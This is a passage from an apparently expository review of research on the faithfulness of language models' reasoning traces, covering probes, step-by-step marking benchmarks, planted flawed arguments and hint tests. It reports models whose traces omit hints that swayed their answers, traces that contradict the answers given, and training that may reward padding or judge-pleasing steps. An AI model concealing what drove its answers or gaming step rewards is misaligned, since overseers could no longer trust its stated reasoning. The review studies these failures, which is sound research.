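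A probe's success doesn't prove that the model had worked out the answer, because the probe learns from labelled examples and may do some of the work itself. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a second test that used only the model's own scores. If s_y(x) is the log-probability of answer y to question x, the corrected choice is the answer with the highest value of

s_y(x) + c_y,

where c_y is a constant for each answer that stays the same for every question. One constant is zero. The researchers set the other two so that each answer came up equally often on a separate set of unlabelled questions.

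In one case where the right answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" raised them to −2.64 and −4.63, so the highest-scoring answer changed from "unknown" to "true". Because adding two constants doesn't change how the model reasons, it can only remove a general preference for one answer and reveal differences between questions that were already in the scores.

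The correction raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2% on the synthetic test and from 33.4% to 67.8% on ProofWriter, which presents similar logic in ordinary language. The 4B and 9B models mostly gained between 9 and 34 points, while the 2B model gained only about 5. Using 25 unlabelled questions was enough for most of the improvement. On ProofWriter, the corrected answers were about 30 points more accurate than the same answers shuffled among the questions, so the gain didn't come merely from a more balanced mix of answers.

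In these tests, the facts in the prompt evidently influenced the scores but rarely changed the chosen answer. The final answers alone would suggest that the model had not used the facts.

The researchers made the correction knowing that the three answers were equally common, which users often would not know about their own questions. The correction fixed 474 of the 9B model's ProofWriter answers but made 130 correct ones wrong. It gave no reliable gain for the older Pythia models, and none for Qwen3.5-9B on a test where that model was already 63.8% accurate. The original failure may come partly from the scoring method, which doesn't let the model reason before answering. Yan and colleagues suggest that the problem should shrink when the model writes its answers freely, but they didn't test this.

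### Facts that models store but do not state

Researchers report a similar gap for facts a model learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. It tests storage by prompting the model to reproduce a fact in its original context, and argues that recall is the main obstacle. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can rank the right answer highest internally and still repeatedly fail to give it.

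Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show why the definition of "the answer" matters. They asked models factual questions without supplying any documents. Just before each model produced its first word, they checked whether its middle layers scored the right answer's first token higher than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind. The right answer's token scored higher in a substantial share of failures, although the model then output a different token.

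They then raised the internal support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in most failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. A first token can be just a fragment of a name, so reading it from a hidden state is much weaker evidence than reading the whole answer.

Probes may not detect whether a model knows the truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. False answers based on familiar associations can go through almost the same internal steps as true ones. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct from that model's own hidden states with probes that use a different model's hidden states. On factual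 questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own states gave an advantage of only about 5%. Such probes may therefore largely detect how hard the question is, which can be detected just as well from other models' hidden states.

### Looking for the passage's influence

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They compared prompts that had no document with prompts that had one relevant, misleading or random document.

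Random documents moved the hidden state far from its no-document position, while relevant ones moved it only a little. In the later layers, the states for relevant documents moved back towards the no-document state. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm information a model already has, and have limited effect on questions it can't answer without them.

Their accuracy figures suggest otherwise. They define "hard" questions as those a model gets wrong without documents. With one relevant document, the three models answered 62% to 81% of the hard questions correctly on three of the four question sets. With a random document, the figure was below 9%. The relevant documents therefore changed most of the answers while barely moving the hidden state, so a small shift in the right direction can evidently be enough to correct an answer.

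The large shifts may instead reflect refusals. Given a random document, Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer correctly without one. With either a relevant document or no document, the model is about to give an answer, which may be why its hidden states look alike in those two cases. Even with relevant documents, Gemma gave wrong answers to 27.8% of the hard TriviaQA questions and declined another 7.0%, though some of the documents counted as relevant contained only part of the necessary information.

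Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, tried to trace how information moves through the model. They built attribution graphs, in which each point is a token at a particular layer and each arrow estimates how much one point contributed to another. The estimates come from a simplified copy of the model, which replaces some components with approximations that are easier to analyse.

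The study compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a few central points. A classifier trained on the graphs was, on average, 11.53% more accurate at predicting whether an answer was right than the model was when asked to judge its own answers.

Guo and colleagues describe the wrong answers as "unfaithful", but their labels record only whether an answer was correct. The search also didn't guarantee that the passages contained the evidence. Some of the differences between the graphs may therefore come from missing evidence or harder questions, and the classifier may be detecting those differences.

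A second experiment used 667 questions with both supporting and irrelevant passages in the prompt. When the model answered wrongly, the parts of the question influenced one another less in the early layers, and the question was more strongly linked to answer words that matched the passages. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model selecting text that resembles the question before determining what the question requires. If so, the model used the passages but relied on the wrong parts, a different fault from the one Pandey describes.

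Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the others. In the early layers, they strengthened the links within the question by 50% and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the links between the question and the developing answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more right answers. This is better evidence than the graphs alone because they changed the process and observed the result. Arbitrary changes of the same size would show whether the gain depends on the particular links they chose.

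## Checking the reasoning behind right answers

Few users can inspect a model's internals, but many can read its reasoning trace and compare it with the evidence. Researchers do this systematically by having people or other models mark each step as supported or unsupported. They then compare the marks with the final answer to see how often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning.

### How GRACE marks a trace

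Pham and colleagues drew on four question sets for their benchmark, GRACE. Two of them, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require facts from several passages. The other two, ReClor and LogiQA, contain logic questions from American business and law school admission tests and from Chinese civil service exams. Many exam questions introduce new facts, for example by asking what would weaken an argument. They kept only questions that could be answered from the passage alone, which excluded 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

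Ten models answered the questions: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, and eight open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They were prompted to reason step by step using only the passages.

To classify the errors, the researchers had a model write free-form descriptions of what was wrong with more than 30,000 unsupported steps. A program grouped the descriptions into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight types. Descriptions from another model led to the same eight types, though in different proportions.

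| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | No passage says where the director Mario Bava died, but the model infers Rome because the only Polish embassy mentioned is there |
| Contradiction | The passage says the French won at Borodino, and the model says the Russians did |
| Confusion | The model gives Finland the Dutch name for a type of college, although the passage gives the Finnish one |
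| Evidence neglect | The model says no passage dates the Circus Maximus, but one does |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to have influence, and the model makes the inability to unite the requirement |
| Wrong argument reading | The model makes Napoleon a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Rule violation | The passage rules out Canada for Berto, and the model sends him there |
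| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" genetic advances become "every" advance |

The first four types come from the fact-combining questions and the last four from the logic questions.

Three model judges then labelled every step of about 160,000 traces. All three agreed on whether a step was supported in 79.2% of cases. For the human-marked test set, the researchers chose 437 traces, containing 2,044 steps, on which the judges disagreed. Two people marked each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error.

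### What the 49.5% refers to

Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. This is a percentage of the flawed traces, so it doesn't measure what share of right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

If half of a system's flawed traces end in right answers, the share of its right answers that have flawed traces can still be low or high. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 traces are flawed. If 50 of those and 800 of the other 900 end in right answers, then 50 of the 850 right answers, or 6%, have flawed traces. If instead 800 traces are flawed, and 400 of those and 150 of the other 200 end in right answers, then the share is 400 of 550, or 73%.

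Pham and colleagues wanted a hard test for automatic checkers, so they left out the traces on which the judges readily agreed, including many with no errors. Between 29% and 49% of the steps in the test set were unsupported, depending on the question set, but those rates describe difficult cases rather than a model's ordinary output.

The paper illustrates two ways for a flawed trace to reach the right answer. One is recall, as when the model supplied the link between a football club and Stockholm from memory. The other is self-correction. In one ReClor question, a principle says that a seller who knows an item is defective but tells the buyer it is sound commits fraud. Wilton knew very little about the condition of a bicycle and told the buyer it was in good order, but the brakes turned out to be defective. In its first step, the model classified this as fraud. In its second, it identified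 that Wilton didn't know about the defect, and it then chose the right option. The first step is still an error, although the model corrected it before answering.

### How many right answers have a flaw

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, by Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), is a better basis for estimating the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, because they did not select responses for difficulty. They sampled 1,300 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA and kept the 866 whose supplied passages supported only the reference answer. Three open-weight models answered each question. Two people marked each of the 2,598 responses, and a third settled disagreements.

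The models answered 2,114 questions correctly, or 81.4%. The published counts imply that at least 187 of those right answers, about 9%, had an unsupported step. About 35% of the 539 traces with an unsupported step reached the right answer. Like the GRACE figure, this second percentage is a share of flawed traces rather than right answers.

The 9% is an average over very different question sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also marked these responses, and we can use its scores to calculate the minimum share of right answers whose trace contained an unsupported step or failed to establish the answer.

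| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | under 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 8% | 42% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 13% | 50% |

Even when a model's answers are right, its reasoning can be almost faultless on one dataset and poor on another. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three datasets, with accuracy of 49% to 66%.

These figures probably underestimate the rate for questions on ordinary documents. Of the 434 questions that the screening removed, 38% lacked a link between the facts. The question about the Stockholm airport has this kind of gap, so the screeners would probably have removed it. A model has to fill such a gap from memory, guess or decline to answer, and unsupported steps are much more likely on these questions.

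### Higher estimates from medicine and small models

An older medical study found flaws in more than a third of right answers. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. The model had to write separate sections describing the image, recalling relevant medical knowledge and reasoning to an answer. It got 81.6% right, which was not significantly different from the 77.8% that physicians got without reference material. Physicians got 95.2% with reference material.

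The physicians then marked GPT-4V's explanations, with the journal's explanations for reference. They found a flaw in 35.5% of the right answers, or about 60 of 169. Most of the flaws were in the image descriptions, which were faulty in 27.2% of the right answers. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two pictures showed the same condition from different angles.

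Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician mark 34 of the cases, the markers agreed least about the image descriptions, which had the most reported flaws (kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning). Physicians who did better on the quiz also tended to find more flaws, so the weaker ones may have missed some. But the 35.5% may include descriptions that left out minor details, since these could be marked "partially correct". GPT-4V wrote these answers in October 2023 and March 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

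In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) gives a much higher estimate: 50% to 69% of small models' right answers involve "fundamentally flawed reasoning". The study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, science questions and HotpotQA. The 50% to 69% range covers the models' averages, and results on individual question sets range from 44% to 84%.

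Model judges gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and is counted as flawed, but a five-step trace with one wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. A four-step trace with two slightly imperfect steps, scored 0.5 each, also averages 0.75. The percentage of traces counted as flawed therefore depends partly on their length, and a trace below the cut-off need not contain a fundamental error.

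A more serious problem is that the judges were apparently marking steps against text that the models never saw in the ordinary runs. Under the prompt in the appendix, a judge decides whether the "Context" fully supports the step. For HotpotQA, the context was the supporting sentences, and for the other two sets it was a reference breakdown of the solution. A judge following the prompt would reject a true fact that the model remembered, or a valid calculation that used a different method. The judge would also tend to give higher marks when the model had seen the context, which may explain some of the improvement that Advani attributes to retrieval.

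The judge model and scoring scale also differ between the main text and the appendix, so it isn't clear which procedure produced the results. The estimate may be right for some tasks, but it is much weaker evidence than the human marking by Chu and colleagues.

### Right answers without a valid argument

The format of a question can make it easy to reach a right answer without sound reasoning. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) turned the same problems into short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. For the last two formats, people marked the reasoning separately from the answer, and a response passed only if every step was right. The table shows the true/false results on 300 bAbI problems, each of which requires the model to combine three facts from a short story.

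| | "True" is correct: answer right | "True" is correct: reasoning right | "False" is correct: answer right | "False" is correct: reasoning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 30.7% | 19.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 48.7% | 92.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 68.3% |

Gemma answered "True" to most questions regardless of the facts, so it scored nearly 100% when that was the right answer. In at least 68% of those cases, its reasoning was wrong. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "False", and when the right answer was "True" it often reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Accuracy can therefore understate the quality of a model's reasoning as well as overstate it. These models date from late 2024 or earlier. Generally only one person marked each response, but a gap of nearly 69 points between correct answers and correct reasoning is too large for careless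 marking to explain.

In mathematics, a short final answer can hide a missing proof. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced IneqMath, which turns proofs into questions with checkable answers. One way to do this is to ask for the largest constant C such that

a + b ≥ C√(ab)

for all positive a and b. If a and b are both 1, the left side is 2 and the square root is 1, so C can't be more than 2. A model could try a few more values and correctly answer "2" without showing that the inequality holds for every a and b.

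The test has 200 new problems, written by people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The prompt requires rigorous steps. One model judge checks the final answer, and four others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic errors. The overall score counts only solutions that pass all five checks.

| Model (June 2025) | Answer right | Answer right and no fault found |
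|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of 24 models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Grok 3 mini gave almost twice as many right answers as o3, but o3 produced more than three times as many solutions without a detected fault. Someone who chose between them by answer accuracy would have picked the worse model for writing proofs. Logical gaps were the main problem. The judges found them in 85.0% of solutions on average, and found arithmetic errors in only 6.8%.

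The results in the table also depend on a limit of 10,000 tokens per solution. With a higher limit, o3's overall score rose to about 31%. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the scores don't show what current models can prove. The scores also measure deduction rather than the use of documents, because each problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

### Sound steps that do not lead to the answer

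Checking steps one at a time can also miss failures. In an example from Chu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The trace included the correct facts that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It also included the correct conclusion that Jewison was born first. The model then answered "*Please Give*". Every step is supported, so checking each one separately would not reveal the error.

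The researchers therefore ask two further questions about each trace, whether it pursues what the question asked and whether its claims establish the answer given. They found 145 responses in which every step was sound but the trace failed at least one of these tests:

- In 51, the trace pursued the wrong target.
- In 69, it established the right answer, but the model gave a different one.
- In 25, it stopped short of establishing the right answer.

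They then tried three established tools for checking claims against evidence, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore. They set each tool's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the good traces. The best tool caught only 11.0% of the 145 failures. This is unsurprising, because the tools check for unsupported claims and these traces had none. But even on traces that did contain an unsupported step, the best tool caught 40.8%.

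Two other checkers, which were given no evidence, did better. One compared the trace with the question and caught 66.7% of the traces that pursued the wrong target. The other compared the trace with the answer and caught 56.5% of the cases in which the model contradicted its own conclusion.

Comparing each answer with the reference would have caught 132 of the 145 responses (91%), because their answers were wrong. The other 13 would pass both an accuracy test and a perfect check of each step. Step marking is therefore useful in addition to answer accuracy, but is a poor replacement for it.

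### How far to trust the marks

Human marking is slow, and markers sometimes disagree. In the study by Chu and colleagues, two markers agreed on 95.1% of steps but only 89.9% of whole traces, because a single disputed step can change the verdict on a trace. Almost a third of the responses needed another marker to settle a disagreement.

Automatic marking is cheaper than human marking but less accurate. On the human-marked GRACE traces, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 81.5%, calculated over steps instead of words. GPT-5.4 reached 78.5% and Llama 3.1 8B only 45.8%. Models would probably do better on ordinary traces, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which their judges disagreed. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 68.8% to 77.5% when its instructions for labelling steps as supported or not also included the four error types for that kind of question.

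The IneqMath judges also have a high average accuracy that hides one weak judge. When Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels, three of the four step judges were right at least 91% of the time, but the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time. Since a solution has to pass every judge, one unreliable judge can distort the overall score.

Formal logic might seem to offer a way around these disagreements. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, translate each step into Prolog, a programming language for logic. If P stands for everything established so far and φ for the new claim, the claim follows only if

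P ∧ ¬φ

is impossible, meaning that P can't be true while φ is false. If the program finds a way for both to hold, it has a counterexample to the step.

Translation is the difficult part. A translated step can fail because the model reasoned badly or because the program misrepresented an ordinary sentence. Cui and colleagues found a translation error rate of 20.1% before correction, and reduced it almost to zero by making two independent translations, comparing them and feeding the errors back. Even so, the system's overall F1 on 240 hand-checked cases was 70.7%, the best of the methods they compared. Their labels count every trace with a wrong final answer as faulty, which makes the test easier because a checker can get some cases right just by recognising a wrong answer.

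### Rewarding supported steps

If step marks identify real faults, training on them should improve a model's reasoning. Pham and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version rewarded only the answer, by its word-overlap F1. The other used

reward = answer F1 + (supported steps / all steps),

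with a small model, trained on the GRACE labels, deciding which steps were supported. Both versions also penalised responses in the wrong format.

| Qwen3 model and reward | F1, fact questions | F1, logic questions | Supported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no extra training | 17.7 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.7B, answer only | 39.1 | 53.5 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 40.1 | 56.0 | 74.6 |
| 4B, no extra training | 49.1 | 69.5 | 77.3 |
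| 4B, answer only | 53.8 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| 4B, answer and steps | 55.2 | 72.3 | 78.7 |
| 8B, no extra training | 53.2 | 69.7 | 78.3 |
| 8B, answer only | 60.2 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 63.5 | 73.9 | 79.1 |

Rewarding the answer alone more than doubled the smallest model's score on fact questions but reduced its share of supported steps. The same thing happened to a lesser extent with the 8B model, while the 4B model changed little. Adding the reward for supported steps raised the answer scores and the step scores at every size.

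The improvement in the answers is more convincing than the step scores, because it doesn't depend on a model's ratings of the steps. The step scores in the table come from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the judges that produced the labels for training the small checker, so the trained models may have partly learned to write steps that this judge rates highly. A second judge, Gemma, gave similar results, but a Gemma model had also helped to produce the labels. The reward could also encourage padding, since adding an obvious supported step raises the average score without improving the argument.

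Accuracy and the support for individual reasoning steps are common measures, and both can improve while the link between the reasoning and the answer weakens. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate well-supported responses and tested it on MuSiQue. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 70.1%, and the share of traces with only supported steps rose from 43.1% to 81.3%. But the share of traces that addressed the question and established the answer given fell from 71.8% to 62.5%.

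The paper's own training method adds paired examples in which changing the evidence must change the reasoning, changing the question must change the whole trace, and changing the trace must change the answer. On the same test, this method raised accuracy to 81.2% and brought the share of traces that established their answer back up to 72.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading for these comparisons.

### When a flawed step matters

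One objection to this marking is that many flawed steps do no harm. In the Wilton trace, for example, the model corrected its mistake before answering. The Stockholm trace also contained a remark that the club Malmö FF is based in Malmö. The remark is true and did not affect the answer, but no passage stated it, so it would have been enough by itself to make the step unsupported. A tally of flawed traces counts such a remark the same as an invented fact on which the whole answer depends.

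Flawed reasoning usually goes with wrong answers, however. In the sample from Chu and colleagues, about 35% of traces with an unsupported step reached the right answer, compared with about 94% of those without one. Some of this gap must arise because hard questions produce both unsupported steps and wrong answers. But such a large gap would be hard to explain if most unsupported steps were harmless.

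If a reasoning flaw leaves the answer correct, its importance also depends on how the answer is used. It doesn't matter to a traveller asking about the airport whether Bromma's location came from the model's training or the documents, but it does matter to someone who has to justify a decision from the documents.

A more fundamental objection is that the written steps may not have produced the answer. In the true/false tests, Song and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the answer before the reasoning, in which case the reasoning can't have led to the answer. And in the 69 cases where a sound trace established the right answer but the model gave another, the trace's conclusion evidently didn't determine the answer. When the reasoning comes first and agrees with the answer, reading it can't show whether it produced the answer, so researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether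 the answer changes.

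## Altering the stated reasoning and the citations

Reading a trace or a citation can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers alter the input or the trace and run the model again. Some change the trace to see whether the answer changes. Others add a hint to the question to see whether the trace mentions it, or add words to a passage to see whether the citation changes.

The simplest alteration is to remove the trace, which many papers call a "chain of thought" or CoT. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently didn't need the trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how much models depended on their traces and found that, within one family, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than smaller or larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined that result. Its main objection is that the measure partly reflects how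 capable the model is, because a model that can answer an easy question without written steps will keep its answer when the steps are removed.

### Planting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put a wrong argument into the trace instead. Their benchmark has 7,186 items covering programming, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and reviews of scientific papers. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers ran each model once as usual and once with the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, so that the model would continue it as its own.

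A model judge then identified the "stance" of each part of the response, meaning the answer that part supports. A pair of runs counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Consistent stance:** in both runs, each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or identifies the error that made it change.
- **Causal influence:** the planted argument changes the answer that the model's own reasoning supports, or the final answer.

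If r and a are the reasoning and answer in the ordinary run, r′ and a′ are the model's continued reasoning and answer after the planted argument, and S is the stance, causal influence means that

S(r′) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a).

The researchers scored only the pairs in which the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning. Across twelve open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B.

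Most of the inconsistencies appeared only after the error was planted. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-32B's stance was consistent 99.1% of the time and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 92.6% of the time. The 49.7% therefore measures how models respond to a planted error, not how often their ordinary traces contradict their answers.

### When a model spots the error

In one mathematics item, a model correctly gave a minimum distance as 4. The planted argument gave 16, the square of the distance. The model's stance was consistent because it pointed out this mistake before answering 4 again. But its reasoning and answer supported 4 in both runs, so under the formula the planted argument had no causal influence and the pair counts as unfaithful.

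The table shows how the definitions treat the main possibilities, assuming that the ordinary run was consistent.

| Response to the planted argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Adopts the error and gives the wrong answer | Faithful |
| Identifies the error and returns to its original answer | Unfaithful |
| Returns to its original answer without mentioning the error | Unfaithful |
| Identifies the error and reaches an answer it had not given before | Faithful |

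The second and fourth rows can involve identical text. In a law question about when a confession is inadmissible, the planted argument supported the option in which the suspect was not in custody. Magistral Small objected to the argument and correctly chose the involuntary confession. Han and colleagues present this as a faithful self-correction. For their formula to classify it that way, the model must have supported a different answer somewhere in its ordinary run. If it had supported the correct answer throughout that run, the same correction would have counted as unfaithful.

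Some corrections may not be faithful. A model that returns to its original answer may have checked the planted argument carefully, or it may have settled on the answer from the question alone and worked around the argument. The test can't distinguish between these, so "undetermined" would be a better label than "unfaithful".

We can estimate how many cases this affects. If both runs are consistent but the planted argument had no influence, the model must have identified the flaw, because returning to its original answer without doing so would have made the second run inconsistent. Every case that fails only the causal influence condition is therefore an open correction. The published breakdown appears to list each unfaithful case under one type of failure. If the cases listed under causal influence failed only that condition, about 36% of the unfaithful cases were open corrections, and counting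 them as faithful would lower the unfaithful rate from about 50% to 32%. The rate would fall less if some of those cases were also inconsistent.

The planted arguments also varied in quality. Human reviewers made 20 judgements per task and approved the argument in 13 for programming, 15 for mathematics, and at least 19 for each of the other tasks. Programming and mathematics also had the lowest faithfulness scores, 24.2% and 28.1%. Models may have rejected some of the arguments in these two tasks because they were unconvincing.

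The method requires control over the start of a model's reasoning, which companies generally don't allow. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers put the planted argument in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. The models sometimes treated the argument as someone else's work, so their results aren't comparable with those of the other models. The table of results also contains an error. It lists 13.25% of GPT-5.1's outputs as faithful but only 10.10% as consistent after planting, even though an output must be consistent after planting to count as faithful.

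### Accuracy and training in RFEval

Han and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not a reliable proxy for faithfulness. They compared the two for each combination of model and task. After removing the average differences between models and between tasks, they found a correlation of 0.090 (95% interval −0.141 to 0.312).

This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The planted argument always favours a wrong answer, so a model that adopts it is scored as faithful but answers wrongly, while a model that openly rejects it and keeps its right answer is scored as unfaithful. This scoring could hide a positive relationship between accuracy and faithfulness. The correlation also uses averages for whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to have a faithful trace.

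The inconsistent cases are better evidence for the conclusion, because an answer that contradicts its trace can still be right.

The same scoring problem affects the comparison of training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. Adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that RLVR rewards right answers without encouraging models to keep their reasoning consistent with those answers.

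However, models trained this way may just have become better at rejecting planted errors. For the MiMo version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, 69.3% of the unfaithful cases were failures of causal influence. A version with RLVR alone had a higher faithfulness score, 58.7%, and only 38.4% of its unfaithful cases were of that type. Without those failures, 16.5% of all outputs were unfaithful with both kinds of training and 25.4% with RLVR alone, so the version with both did better. Han and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the versions with only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of adding RLVR remains unclear.

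### Dependence within the trace

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without planting a wrong answer. For each step in a trace, they identified the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measured how much the model's prediction of the step depended on that set and how much it depended on the rest of the earlier trace. If D₂ is the first amount and D₁ the second, added up over the trace and the answer, the unfaithful share is

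D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

Suppose a model tries one calculation, abandons it and starts another. D₁ rises if the abandoned calculation still strongly affects the later steps, even though they don't logically need it.

On mathematics questions and questions that combine several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness, but it was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer. This supports the conclusion in *RFEval* with a measure that doesn't penalise models for keeping a right answer. But the measure is ambiguous in its own way, because an earlier step may affect the wording of a later one without affecting the argument. It also covers only links within the response, so a trace could score well even if the model supplied all its facts from memory instead of the documents.

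### Hints that the trace does not mention

In a hint test, researchers change the question and let the model write its own trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first had a model answer a multiple-choice question. They then added a hint favouring a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought that option was correct. If the model switched to that option, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

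In tests of three small models on three question sets, with three kinds of hint, the trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of such cases. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, or was a set of black squares beside the suggested option, almost no traces mentioned it. These rates are approximate because the model used to check the traces was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

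Larger reasoning models also leave hints out of their stated reasoning. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint and found that models disclosed them less than 20% of the time. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post on that study, adds that rewarding right answers made the traces only slightly more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

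However, how often a model discloses a hint depends greatly on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint in the text had influenced a reasoning model. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace in 69.7% of these cases. The rates were 35.5% and 53.9% for two kinds of hint that relied on social pressure, and 77.7% and 79.4% for two that involved breaking rules. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the hints.

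A reasoning trace can also affect a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons for avoiding an expected answer into models' reasoning. One inserted reason for avoiding Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. These insertions changed the answers, but the models did not disclose this influence when asked.

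### Does an incomplete trace count as unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short written explanation can't include everything that affected an answer, so a trace may omit the professor's opinion and still contain reasoning that the model used.

They tested this by replacing traces that did not mention the hint with three dots. If the answer changed, the original trace had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in up to 60% for one small Llama model. The remaining cases are harder to interpret, because the hint was still in the question and may have been enough to produce the same answer.

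They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let x be the original question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the traces the model wrote for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by the trace it wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the trace must have carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. Results for larger models were mixed. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

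This shows that traces can affect answers, but some of these traces may already have stated the hinted answer. A trace that ends "so the answer is B" would make B more likely even if the earlier steps had no effect. A trace can also pass a hint's influence on to the answer and still mislead the reader, who sees an argument for B but not the professor's opinion that prompted it.

A third test sampled many traces for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, at least one did close to 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that many single traces are merely incomplete. But if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, and someone who read only one trace would still miss the hint in most cases.

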